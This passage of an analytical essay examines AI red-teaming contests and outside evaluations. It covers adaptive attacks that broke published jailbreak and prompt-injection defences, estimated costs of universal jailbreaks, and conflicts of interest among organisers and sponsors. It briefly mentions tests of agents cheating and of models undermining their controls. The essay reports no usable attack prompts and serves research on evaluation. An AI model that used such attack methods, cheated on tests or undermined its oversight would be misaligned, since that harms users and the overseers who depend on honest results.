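| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve the range until 2027. Both successful models did original security research while solving it, which UK AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before.

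The network had no human defenders, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore don't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-guarded company. UK AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models' new behaviour suggests they can do more than the test required. That seems reasonable as a judgement of the models' skill, but less so as a forecast of how they would do against an alert security team.

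In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), UK AISI says it expects to test other companies' models in future. A test can rank models by success rate only while some of them succeed part of the time, and OpenAI's models went straight from never solving the Zero Energy range to always solving it. The range helped confirm OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. It can still show whether a rival has caught up, and times and costs can still separate the models that succeed. But the range took more time to build than the time it remained unsolved, and UK AISI will need another one to find out how much further the best models can go.

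## Do the results of these contests hold up?

A company whose model has the lowest break rate would like customers to take that as evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on what the attackers knew, who they were and what they could win. The 2017 NeurIPS contest on adversarial images is a useful first case because other researchers have had years to attack its winning defenses.

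### The winning defences of 2017

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest in which the attackers had never seen the classifiers they were trying to fool and couldn't query them. The organisers tested 156 attacks on 107 defences and ranked the defences by average accuracy. The winning defence classified 95.3% of the altered images correctly, and the runner-up 92.4%.

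They also calculated each defence's accuracy against the attack that hurt it most. On that measure the winner scored only 11.8% and the runner-up 25.2%. The best result, 53.6%, came from an entry that had finished 24th with an average of 87.2%. A real attacker would use the most damaging attack available, so a cautious user might well have preferred the 24th-placed defence to the winner.

One of the organisers' baselines did even worse, scoring 1.9% against its most damaging attack. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), the model's creators had published it after the first round, which let attackers study it. That probably explains part of the low score.

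In 2018 researchers with full access to published versions of the top two methods broke both. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) broke the winner's method, which uses a neural network to clean up each image before classifying it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) broke the runner-up's method, which randomly resizes and pads each image. The runner-up's designers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind broke both methods.

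| Test | What the attackers knew | Accuracy of winner's method | Accuracy of runner-up's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, average of all attacks | Neither the defence nor its responses | 95.3% | 92.4% |
| Contest, most damaging attack | Neither the defence nor its responses | 11.8% | 25.2% |
| Retests by Athalye and Carlini and by Athalye and colleagues | The whole defence, except its random choices | 0% | 0% |
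| Retest by Uesato and colleagues | The whole defence, except its random choices | 0% | Under 1% |

The later attackers needed no bigger changes to the images than the contest allowed. The contest set a limit of between 4 and 16 on how far attackers could shift each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255. Athalye and Carlini used a limit of 4, and Uesato and colleagues used 2.

The test gave attackers full access, but the winning method's designers had only claimed protection against attackers who didn't know it was there. Athalye and Carlini reply that such protection isn't useful, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present. They add that, in their experience, defences that fail with full access tend to fail without it too.

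The defences weakened much less, though, under rules close to the contest's own. In March 2018, *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* reported an attack that fooled three leading defences and three baselines 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the winning attack of 2017. Uesato and colleagues also credit the winning defence with real progress against attackers without access to the model. The contest's scores were accurate, but only for the kind of attacker it had included.

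Uesato and colleagues give a general reason to expect such disappointments. Let *L* be the loss that the best possible attacker could cause and *L*(*f*) the loss that a particular attacker *f* causes in a test. Then

*L* − *L*(*f*) ≥ 0,

because no attacker can do better than the best one. A test can therefore make a defence look safer than it is, but never more dangerous. For the cleaning method, they measured 75% accuracy under the original style of test and 0% under their own, so the earlier test had missed at least 75 percentage points of failure.

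### Twelve defences, tested again in 2025

Defences for language models have done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team came mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and HackAPrompt. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but when the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

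| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard, protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro | Screens incoming text with a separate detector | 0% | 71% |
| MELON, protecting Llama 3.3 70B | Runs the task twice and compares the agent's actions | 23% | 95% |

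The last column counts a test case as broken if the search found any working attack, usually within 800 queries. It therefore measures how often a persistent attacker succeeds, rather than the chance that a single attempt does. The tests differed between defences, and Nasr and colleagues warn against using the results to rank them.

Here too, attackers did better when they knew how the defence worked. Those who knew nothing about MELON succeeded against it 76% of the time, compared with 95% for those who knew exactly how it worked. PIGuard held up better than most defences, but with it switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74% without it.

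These findings also affect benchmarks that have won contest prizes. AgentDojo, which won a first prize in SafeBench, comes with ready-made attacks. In these tests, one of them had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, while the adapted search succeeded in 75% of cases. A developer who tested only with that ready-made attack would have reported a perfect score. Andy Zou of Gray Swan also warned, in a talk titled *Current State of AI Agent Security*, that fixed tests give a false sense of security, though his company sells an alternative to them.

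#### What the human contest added

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 by attacking agents in 40 challenges. Participants beat every challenge, although the organisers hid the models' names and didn't tell them which defences might be running.

People and the automated search both attacked 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

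A typical contestant may therefore be no better than a good program. A crowd has the advantage that its members try different things, and somebody's idea usually works. This is a strong argument for holding contests, but it also makes the results depend on who enters.

### Who takes part and what the prizes reward

Suppose ten experts and 90 beginners each attack a model ten times. The experts succeed on half their attempts and the beginners never succeed, so the model's break rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. If another 900 beginners join and make ten attempts each, the rate drops to 0.5%, although the model hasn't changed and the experts still succeed on half their attempts.

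Nasr and colleagues warn about this effect, and it may explain some odd results in their own contest. They ran each challenge with and without a defence. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. The filter blocks suspicious text, so it is very unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. More likely, better attackers tried the protected version, or people had already practised on the unprotected one.

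The scoring may have contributed too. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, and the shortest one in each challenge won $200. Anyone who found a working attack therefore had good reason to keep submitting shorter versions, each of which could count as another success. The organisers wanted to encourage inventive attacks, but an attack's length doesn't matter to a criminal. In Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest, by contrast, participants earned no extra leaderboard points for breaking the same model twice on the same task.

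As in Gray Swan's contests, a model could be beaten even when very few attacks succeeded. Only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against one version of GPT-5 Mini protected by a defence called Prompt Sandwiching, but that was enough to beat it.

### How instructions steer the search

Organisers also influence the results by telling people what to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions varied in 13 ways, including their length and whether they defined harm. Some only asked people to make the AI behave badly, while others listed detailed categories.

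They then ran an experiment to see how much this matters. They took the instructions from five real exercises, including one by Gray Swan and one by the UK AI Security Institute, and wrote versions of each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail. An AI attacker used each of the 45 resulting sets to write 100 attacks and tried them on five models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results.

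| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

The kind of harm affected the success rate almost as much as the model did. A typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of model. These changes would raise a 15% success rate to about 18% and 19%, respectively. Two contests could therefore rank the same models differently because one covered physical harm and the other psychological harm.

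More detailed instructions didn't always help attackers. On GLM-5.2, the largest model tested, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions mentioned physical harm in general, but 5.3% of the time when they asked for help making a particular poison. The model was probably better at recognising the specific request as dangerous.

The attackers in this experiment were AI agents, and people may respond differently to the same instructions. The findings about examples and definitions are also weaker than those about the kind of harm. Some of the five original texts had examples and others didn't, but another difference between the texts could explain the difference in results. The instructions, the kind of harm and the model together explained only about 10% of the variation in whether an attack worked.

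Feffer and colleagues argue convincingly that organisers should publish their instructions, or at least describe them. If few problems of a certain kind turn up in a contest, readers need to know whether anyone was looking for them.

### Contestants who bring an AI

A contest's ranking used to reflect something about the people in it, but AI has changed that, as capture-the-flag contests in cybersecurity show. Contestants attack deliberately flawed software to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, which proves they have solved the puzzle.

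*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) reports on 41 of the 95 people in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new puzzles. Participants could use an AI assistant, and the researchers recorded what they asked it. As the contest went on, teams handed the assistant larger and larger parts of the work. Some people who knew little about security but a lot about AI got competitive scores.

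The researchers also gave the puzzles to AI agents working alone, testing 12 combinations of software and model. The best scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it second, and its model fees came to $96.32. A combination picked in advance might have done worse. But the human players often held their AI assistant back by giving it poor instructions or too little information.

The effect was larger at Insomni'hack, a professional event. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, report that the top team there solved 27 of 30 puzzles using AI. One of the other three involved a video game on a physical console, and another required contestants to manipulate the organisers in person. At a different event, one team reportedly spent about $8,000 on AI models.

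Macaulay and colleagues argue that organisers need to decide what a contest is for before they can decide whether to allow AI. Their evidence about players' views comes from three interviews and from public discussions on sites such as Reddit and Discord, so it may not be representative. But the argument is sound, and it applies to red teaming too. A contest meant to find talented people needs to limit AI or at least record its use, but banning AI from a contest meant to measure how well a model resists attack makes the test less realistic, as Gray Swan's rule requiring handwritten attacks did in 2025.

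### The price of a reusable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, measures safeguards without a contest. For its AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, it estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works repeatedly.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 known jailbreaking techniques, which can form more than 100 million combinations, and drew 1,000 combinations at random. They tested these on requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination first had to work on at least half of 8 requests in an area, then on at least half of 24 others. They then tested the combinations that passed both rounds on all 72 requests in the area, and FAR.AI called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them.

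An experienced red-teamer also put together 500 combinations by hand. The four models did very differently:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

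The last figure is a statistical lower bound. If more than about 0.3% of all combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would include at least one success more than 95% of the time. So if none of the 1,000 works, it is reasonable to conclude that an attacker choosing at random would need hundreds of attempts, and to estimate a minimum price for those attempts.

#### What the price adds to a break rate

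A break rate counts a lucky success on one question the same as a method that works on nearly everything. FAR.AI counts only such methods, which are much more useful to an attacker. The sponsors of Gray Swan's 2025 contest paid about $2.77 in prizes per break, but each break covered only one task on one model. FAR.AI's $58 would buy a method that works on at least three quarters of the requests in an area.

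FAR.AI also tried the same combinations on every model, so differences in the attackers' skill or enthusiasm can't explain the gap. The results are specific enough to show when an update helps. Ten of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas.

#### Where the price can mislead

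The main weakness is that FAR.AI used only fixed attacks and left out methods that adapt to a model's replies, the kind that broke most of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Timm and colleagues say they excluded these methods because of the cost and plan to add them later. Until they do, the $14,000 figure is weak evidence about skilled attackers who adapt.

The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which would cost far more than $58 to build. Unlike a count of the jailbreaks found, the price presumably includes the fees for using each model, so an expensive model would look safer than a cheap one with the same weaknesses.

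FAR.AI's automatic judge probably made the models look safer than they were. When people checked 600 replies, they found that the judge had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. But nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were correct, so some of the jailbreaks may have produced useless instructions.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), goes further than the technical report by describing $58 as enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested. In the report, $58 is the price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one area, and even the expert combinations included none for biological threats. The announcement does warn that the two strongest models' results don't certify them as secure.

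### What a contest can establish

A working attack proves that a weakness exists, regardless of who found it or how many others failed. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that none exists. Contests are therefore much better at exposing bad defences than at confirming that a defence is good.

These contests can also rank models if all the models face similar attackers under the same rules. Some evidence suggests that such rankings hold when the attacker changes. Timm and colleagues found that the random and expert combinations agreed closely about where Grok and Gemini were weakest, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten pairs of model and area. The experts had far more success, but mostly in the same areas. Changing the measure can affect rankings more than changing the attacker, as the 24th-placed defence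 of 2017 showed.

No number of failed attacks can prove that a model has no weaknesses left. For some image classifiers, researchers can prove mathematically that no sufficiently small change to a particular picture will alter the classifier's answer. Nobody has a comparable proof that a chatbot will never help to build a weapon. Kurakin and colleagues placed their contest between a mathematical proof and a test that designers run on their own defence. That still seems right, as long as the organisers publish what the attackers knew, how long they had and what they stood to win.

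## Who is both referee and interested party?

Organisers and sponsors can have more at stake in a contest than the people who enter it. A contestant might win a few thousand dollars, but a company whose model ranks first can use the result to attract customers. A reader can identify most of these interests by asking who chose the task, who paid, whose systems were tested, who judged, who controls the data and its publication, and who sells something that the result promotes.

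| Event | Chose the task | Paid | Systems tested | Judged | Controls data and publication | Sells something the result promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022 | University researchers and CAIS | Philanthropic funds | Networks made for the contest | Software | The organisers, with some entrants as co-authors | Nobody |
| LLMail-Inject, 2024–25 | A team drawn largely from Microsoft | Microsoft | An imitation email assistant, partly protected by Microsoft's Prompt Shield | Software | Microsoft, which released the attacks | Microsoft |
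| Anthropic's classifier challenge, 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's filters | A Claude model, then Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Gray Swan's agent contest, 2025 | Gray Swan and its co-authors | UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others | 22 models from eight companies, including sponsors | Software and AI models, then UK AISI on appeal | Gray Swan, which gave the sponsoring companies the attacks | Gray Swan and the companies it ranked |
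| Face-detection contest, 2025 | A team that included sponsors' executives | Two makers of detection tools | Entrants' detectors | Software | The organisers, including those executives | Both sponsors |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–25 | DARPA and ARPA-H | The same agencies, with credits from AI companies | Entrants' systems | Software | The organisers, though finalists had to release their systems | The AI companies whose models entrants used |
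| White-Box Estimation Challenge, 2026 | ARC | ARC | Random networks | Software, and ARC for a fifth of the prize money | ARC and AIcrowd, though winners must publish their code | Nobody |

In all seven events a program or an AI model gave the first verdict, so a sponsor that wanted to help its own model would gain little by pressuring a human judge. It would gain more by influencing which tasks to set or what to publish, and those are the jobs that interested parties most often keep.

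The two events with nobody in the last column tested networks that no company sells. This reduced conflicts of interest, but buyers can't use the results to decide which chatbot to trust. A host could test commercial models without involving the companies by buying access like any other customer. But it would then be unable to offer unreleased models, and AI companies generally forbid customers from trying to bypass their safeguards without permission.

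An organiser without a product isn't necessarily neutral either, because people can be as attached to a theory as a company is to a product. ARC sells nothing, but it changed the shape of its networks when a kind of method it didn't favour was winning.

Microsoft and Anthropic have nearly the same answers in the table because each set the task, paid the prizes and tested its own defences. However, outsiders can tally Microsoft's results for themselves but not Anthropic's, so the question about data is probably the most useful of the six.

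### Gray Swan's sponsors and customers

Gray Swan's position is the most complicated of any organiser's in the table because it ranks companies that pay it. When the 2025 contest was already running, Gray Swan announced in *Google DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors* that the two companies had helped to raise the prize fund to $170,000. A sponsor that joins partway through is less likely to have shaped the earlier tasks, though it could in theory comment on later ones. Nothing suggests that either company did.

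The sponsors are also the kind of customer Gray Swan wants. On its sales page for AI developers, Gray Swan offers custom challenges on risks the customer chooses, comparisons with rival models, and safety training that is hard for others to undo after a model's release. A developer can pay Gray Swan to make its model safer, pay again to have the improvement measured, and then see the model on Gray Swan's public tracker.

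Gray Swan sells protection, so it gains when models fail, but it also sells tests, so it gains when customers like their results. The first interest might lead it to set very hard tasks for every model, which would raise the break rates without necessarily changing the ranking. The second is more worrying because it could change the ranking if one company in it is a bigger customer than another.

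Gray Swan's December update to the tracker shows how this could look in practice. It added a result for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model labelled Gray Swan Cygnet, five days after the close of the contest in which the original had been the easiest model to break. If the Cygnet version does better than the original, the result will serve as an advertisement for Gray Swan's work, though the label does tell readers whose version it is. The same update added a credit to Meta on the test of how often agents cheat, which suggests that Meta, whose models Gray Swan has ranked, had some part in that test.

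Gray Swan publishes an independence policy with the tracker's methodology and invites people to report errors. A policy written for a tracker may not suit a contest, where sponsors pay for the prizes, receive the attacks and can sometimes ask not to be named. In both cases, Gray Swan's most useful disclosure would be the share of its revenue that comes from companies whose models it ranks.

### Personal ties

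Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Gray Swan with Matt Fredrikson and Andy Zou. All three wrote *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* with 12 co-authors, including Xander Davies and Robert Kirk of UK AISI. So Gray Swan, the organiser, and UK AISI, the main sponsor, wrote up the results together, and UK AISI had also ruled on appeals.

OpenAI appointed Kolter to its board in August 2024 and soon afterwards made Kolter chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay the release of a model. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Kolter still chaired the committee, sat on the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, and could observe the for-profit company's board meetings but not vote. OpenAI had helped to pay for the 2025 contest and had models in it, so Kolter, who co-wrote the paper, had a duty to a company that the paper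 ranked.

The results don't look like favouritism towards OpenAI, since an Anthropic model came top. The tie may matter more within OpenAI. If staff show the committee a Gray Swan test as evidence that a model is safe, Kolter, who helped to found Gray Swan, would be assessing work that the company sold. The simple solution is for Kolter to step aside from any decision that relies on Gray Swan's work. If OpenAI has a rule requiring this, it doesn't seem to have published it.

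Dan Hendrycks, another author, advised Gray Swan and owned shares in it. In 2024 the political arm of CAIS, which Hendrycks directs, backed a California bill that would have made large AI developers hire outside auditors. Critics pointed out that a company like Gray Swan could profit from such a law. In July 2024 Hendrycks gave up the shares and said the advising would continue without pay. By the 2025 contest, then, Hendrycks had no financial stake in Gray Swan, but had also been advising xAI, which develops the Grok models, since 2023.

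The field is small enough that such overlaps are hard to avoid. Kolter and Hendrycks were two of the four judges of SafeBench, the prize for safety benchmarks. A third judge, Bo Li, had co-founded Virtue AI, which sells protection for AI systems. Two of the three top prizes went to benchmarks on hacked agents and trojans, subjects that are commercially relevant to companies in that business. They are also worthwhile subjects in their own right, and the judges were well qualified to recognise that. An organiser who excluded everyone with a commercial tie might be left with judges who knew much less.

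### How far the safeguards reach

Gray Swan's 2025 contest gave the models code names, which protected against bias among participants. But the organisers knew which model was which, so their choice of tasks could still have been biased.

Having UK AISI rule on appeals was also worthwhile, because a government institute doesn't lose a contract if a company's model does badly. But UK AISI was a sponsor, received the attacks, and needs AI companies to keep giving it early access to their models. Its appeals process also couldn't catch attacks that the automatic judges had wrongly accepted.

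The paper then passed peer review for the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2025. Reviewers can ask whether the scoring makes sense and the conclusions follow from the data, but they can't rerun a month-long contest with almost 2,000 participants. They also have little reason to look into who buys what from the organiser.

Together, these protections cover the middle of the process fairly well, but they did not stop seven models from remaining anonymous in the published results at their developers' request. Companies got this anonymity openly, and it is the clearest advantage they got from the 2025 contest.

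### FrontierMath and the sponsor that owned the test

Tests of what models can do ran into the same trouble earlier. In November 2024 Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch kept the problems secret so that developers couldn't train on them. The best models solved about 2%.

On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in Epoch's benchmark. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark. Over the following weeks it became widely known that OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this.

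Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors, and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch later clarified that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't get. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, personally believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

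When the public version of o3 came out in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because OpenAI had used more computing power for its December result, the public model was different, and Epoch had updated the set of problems. But nobody outside the two organisations could tell how much of the gap each explanation accounted for.

A held-out test set protects a ranking only if the contestants don't have it. OpenAI had paid for this test and owned most of it, and its rivals didn't know. Its score may well have been honest, but the main safeguard against OpenAI training on the problems and scoring much higher was a verbal promise. Epoch could have asked for a written ban on training, a set of problems that OpenAI never saw, and permission to tell the contributors about OpenAI's involvement. All three would have been easy to arrange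 before the launch.

Gray Swan did better on the last point, since it announced its sponsors while participants could still decide whether to take part.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, then the best-known ranking of chatbots. Visitors to the site ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into a rating for each model.

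LMArena let developers test unreleased models on the site and withdraw them without publishing their scores. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4.

Trying many variants raises the best score even if none is better than the others. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a random error with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest rating will be about 2σ too high. If σ is 10 rating points, a developer who publishes only that result gains about 20 points. With a single variant, the expected gain is zero.

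Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with openly available weights had received 29.7% between them. When they trained a model on mixtures with more Arena data, its success rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A developer that gets the most data can therefore learn to please the site's voters, which isn't quite the same as building a better chatbot.

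LMArena objected strongly, saying that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models a year earlier, that every developer was free to submit more variants, and that listing models the public couldn't use would make no sense. It also disputed the assumption that variants are equally good, arguing that if they differ, a developer that picks the best one is using tests as intended. A Google DeepMind researcher disputed the number of private Google models in the study, and Sara Hooker, one of the study's leaders, promised a correction.

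LMArena's point about real differences is fair, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about secrecy, because readers can't separate luck from improvement without knowing how many variants the developer tried. With Llama 4, for example, Meta had already advertised a second-place rating for a version tuned for conversation, and the version people could download later ranked around 32nd.

Many of the critics worked at Cohere, an AI developer whose models appeared on the same leaderboard, so they were interested parties too. The useful part of the study is its counts of models and votes, which others could check whatever they thought of Cohere.

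Gray Swan's services allow something similar. The company offers customers "comparative scoring across checkpoints", which means testing successive versions of a model before release. A developer could release whichever version did best and then appear on the tracker. This is partly good for safety, because the public should want companies to release the version that resists attack. It becomes a problem if that version resists only the kind of attack that Gray Swan uses. The 2025 contest's sponsors also have its attacks, so in any later test based on similar attacks they have an advantage over companies that didn't pay.

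### AEF-1 and Transluce's accounts

Outside evaluators have started to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, which brings many of them together, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, quote its requirement that evaluators get enough technical access for whatever they are testing. Under requirement 2.3, evaluators must publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest, so the strength of the rule depends heavily on what each evaluator puts in its policy.

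The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out a stricter list for evaluators who work inside AI companies. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed it. AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and the evaluators' pay shouldn't depend on what they find. The evaluators also need funding that will continue if their findings are unflattering.

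If anyone applied that list to contests, Gray Swan would fail the condition about other business. Organisations that only evaluate would pass more easily, and several of their leaders signed the letter. The condition would therefore burden some signatories more than others, though that doesn't make it wrong.

Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models, has a detailed *Independence and Transparency Policy*. According to the policy, 6% of Transluce's revenue in 2025 came from the personal wealth of OpenAI employees and 32% from that of Anthropic employees, all as donations without conditions. Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers and, by November 2026, had never carried out a paid evaluation.

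Staff at two companies that Transluce may evaluate provided 38% of its income. Some readers will find that alarming, but it is known only because Transluce published the figures. The donors' wealth presumably depends a good deal on the value of their employers, so an evaluator that embarrassed Anthropic could reasonably worry about next year's donations.

The policy also bars individuals from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependent. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers. It counts the OpenAI Foundation as a developer, so the foundation's money doesn't appear independent just because it came through a charity. But it counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there when giving the money, so the 32% wouldn't include someone who left Anthropic with very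 valuable shares and donated the following month.

### What evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators would be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise within days. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that, according to two people familiar with the talks, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets. Measures under discussion included having staff watch evaluators work and stopping evaluators from working at two AI companies at once.

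The companies also choose their evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says developers bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That may be efficient, but it lets the developer being assessed set the timetable. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI once had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

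Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six people from METR moved in at Anthropic, and that the company can't veto their conclusions.

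A week later, the law professor Aswad asked in the online journal *Just Security* whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight (*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, 2026). METR's first reports under the arrangement came out two weeks after that and support both a hopeful and a gloomy answer.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by describing what is missing. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose Anthropic's cuts and whether its own findings depended on them, and used that right to list, as far as it could, the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

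METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Anthropic sets warning thresholds for AI that might speed up AI research dangerously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold. This suggests METR was doing more than lending its name to the company. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, because they can't see most of what it is based on.

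OpenAI's arrangements are tighter. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, the company named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms for its part:

| Subject | What Transluce and OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks, from early December |
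| Payment | None to Transluce or its staff, though OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Staff | OpenAI must approve each person |
| Further access | Transluce can ask, OpenAI decides, and Transluce publishes what it asked for and the answer |
| Redaction | OpenAI can request cuts to non-public information, and Transluce can disclose if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Transluce can't publish results about them |
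| Full report | Goes to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee |

The ban on results about internal models is a serious restriction, since a company's most capable model is often one it hasn't released. Kolter was chairing the committee at the end of the table after the restructuring. If he still is, a founder of one testing company will receive another's unpublished findings and hear its complaints about access. Transluce doesn't sell protection against jailbreaks, so the two companies aren't close competitors, but a published recusal rule would help here as well.

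Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work in public an essential part of the agreement. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a definite finding.

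Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had been a judge in OpenAI's $500,000 contest the year before. Apollo did not stay quiet, even though OpenAI kept inviting it back. Apollo also has a commercial interest, because it offers a monitoring tool called Watcher and part of its job at OpenAI is to find out whether dangerous reasoning would be detectable.

Researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible people, but agreed that this wasn't the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Both the praise and the criticism seem right.

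### Which remedies would suit a contest

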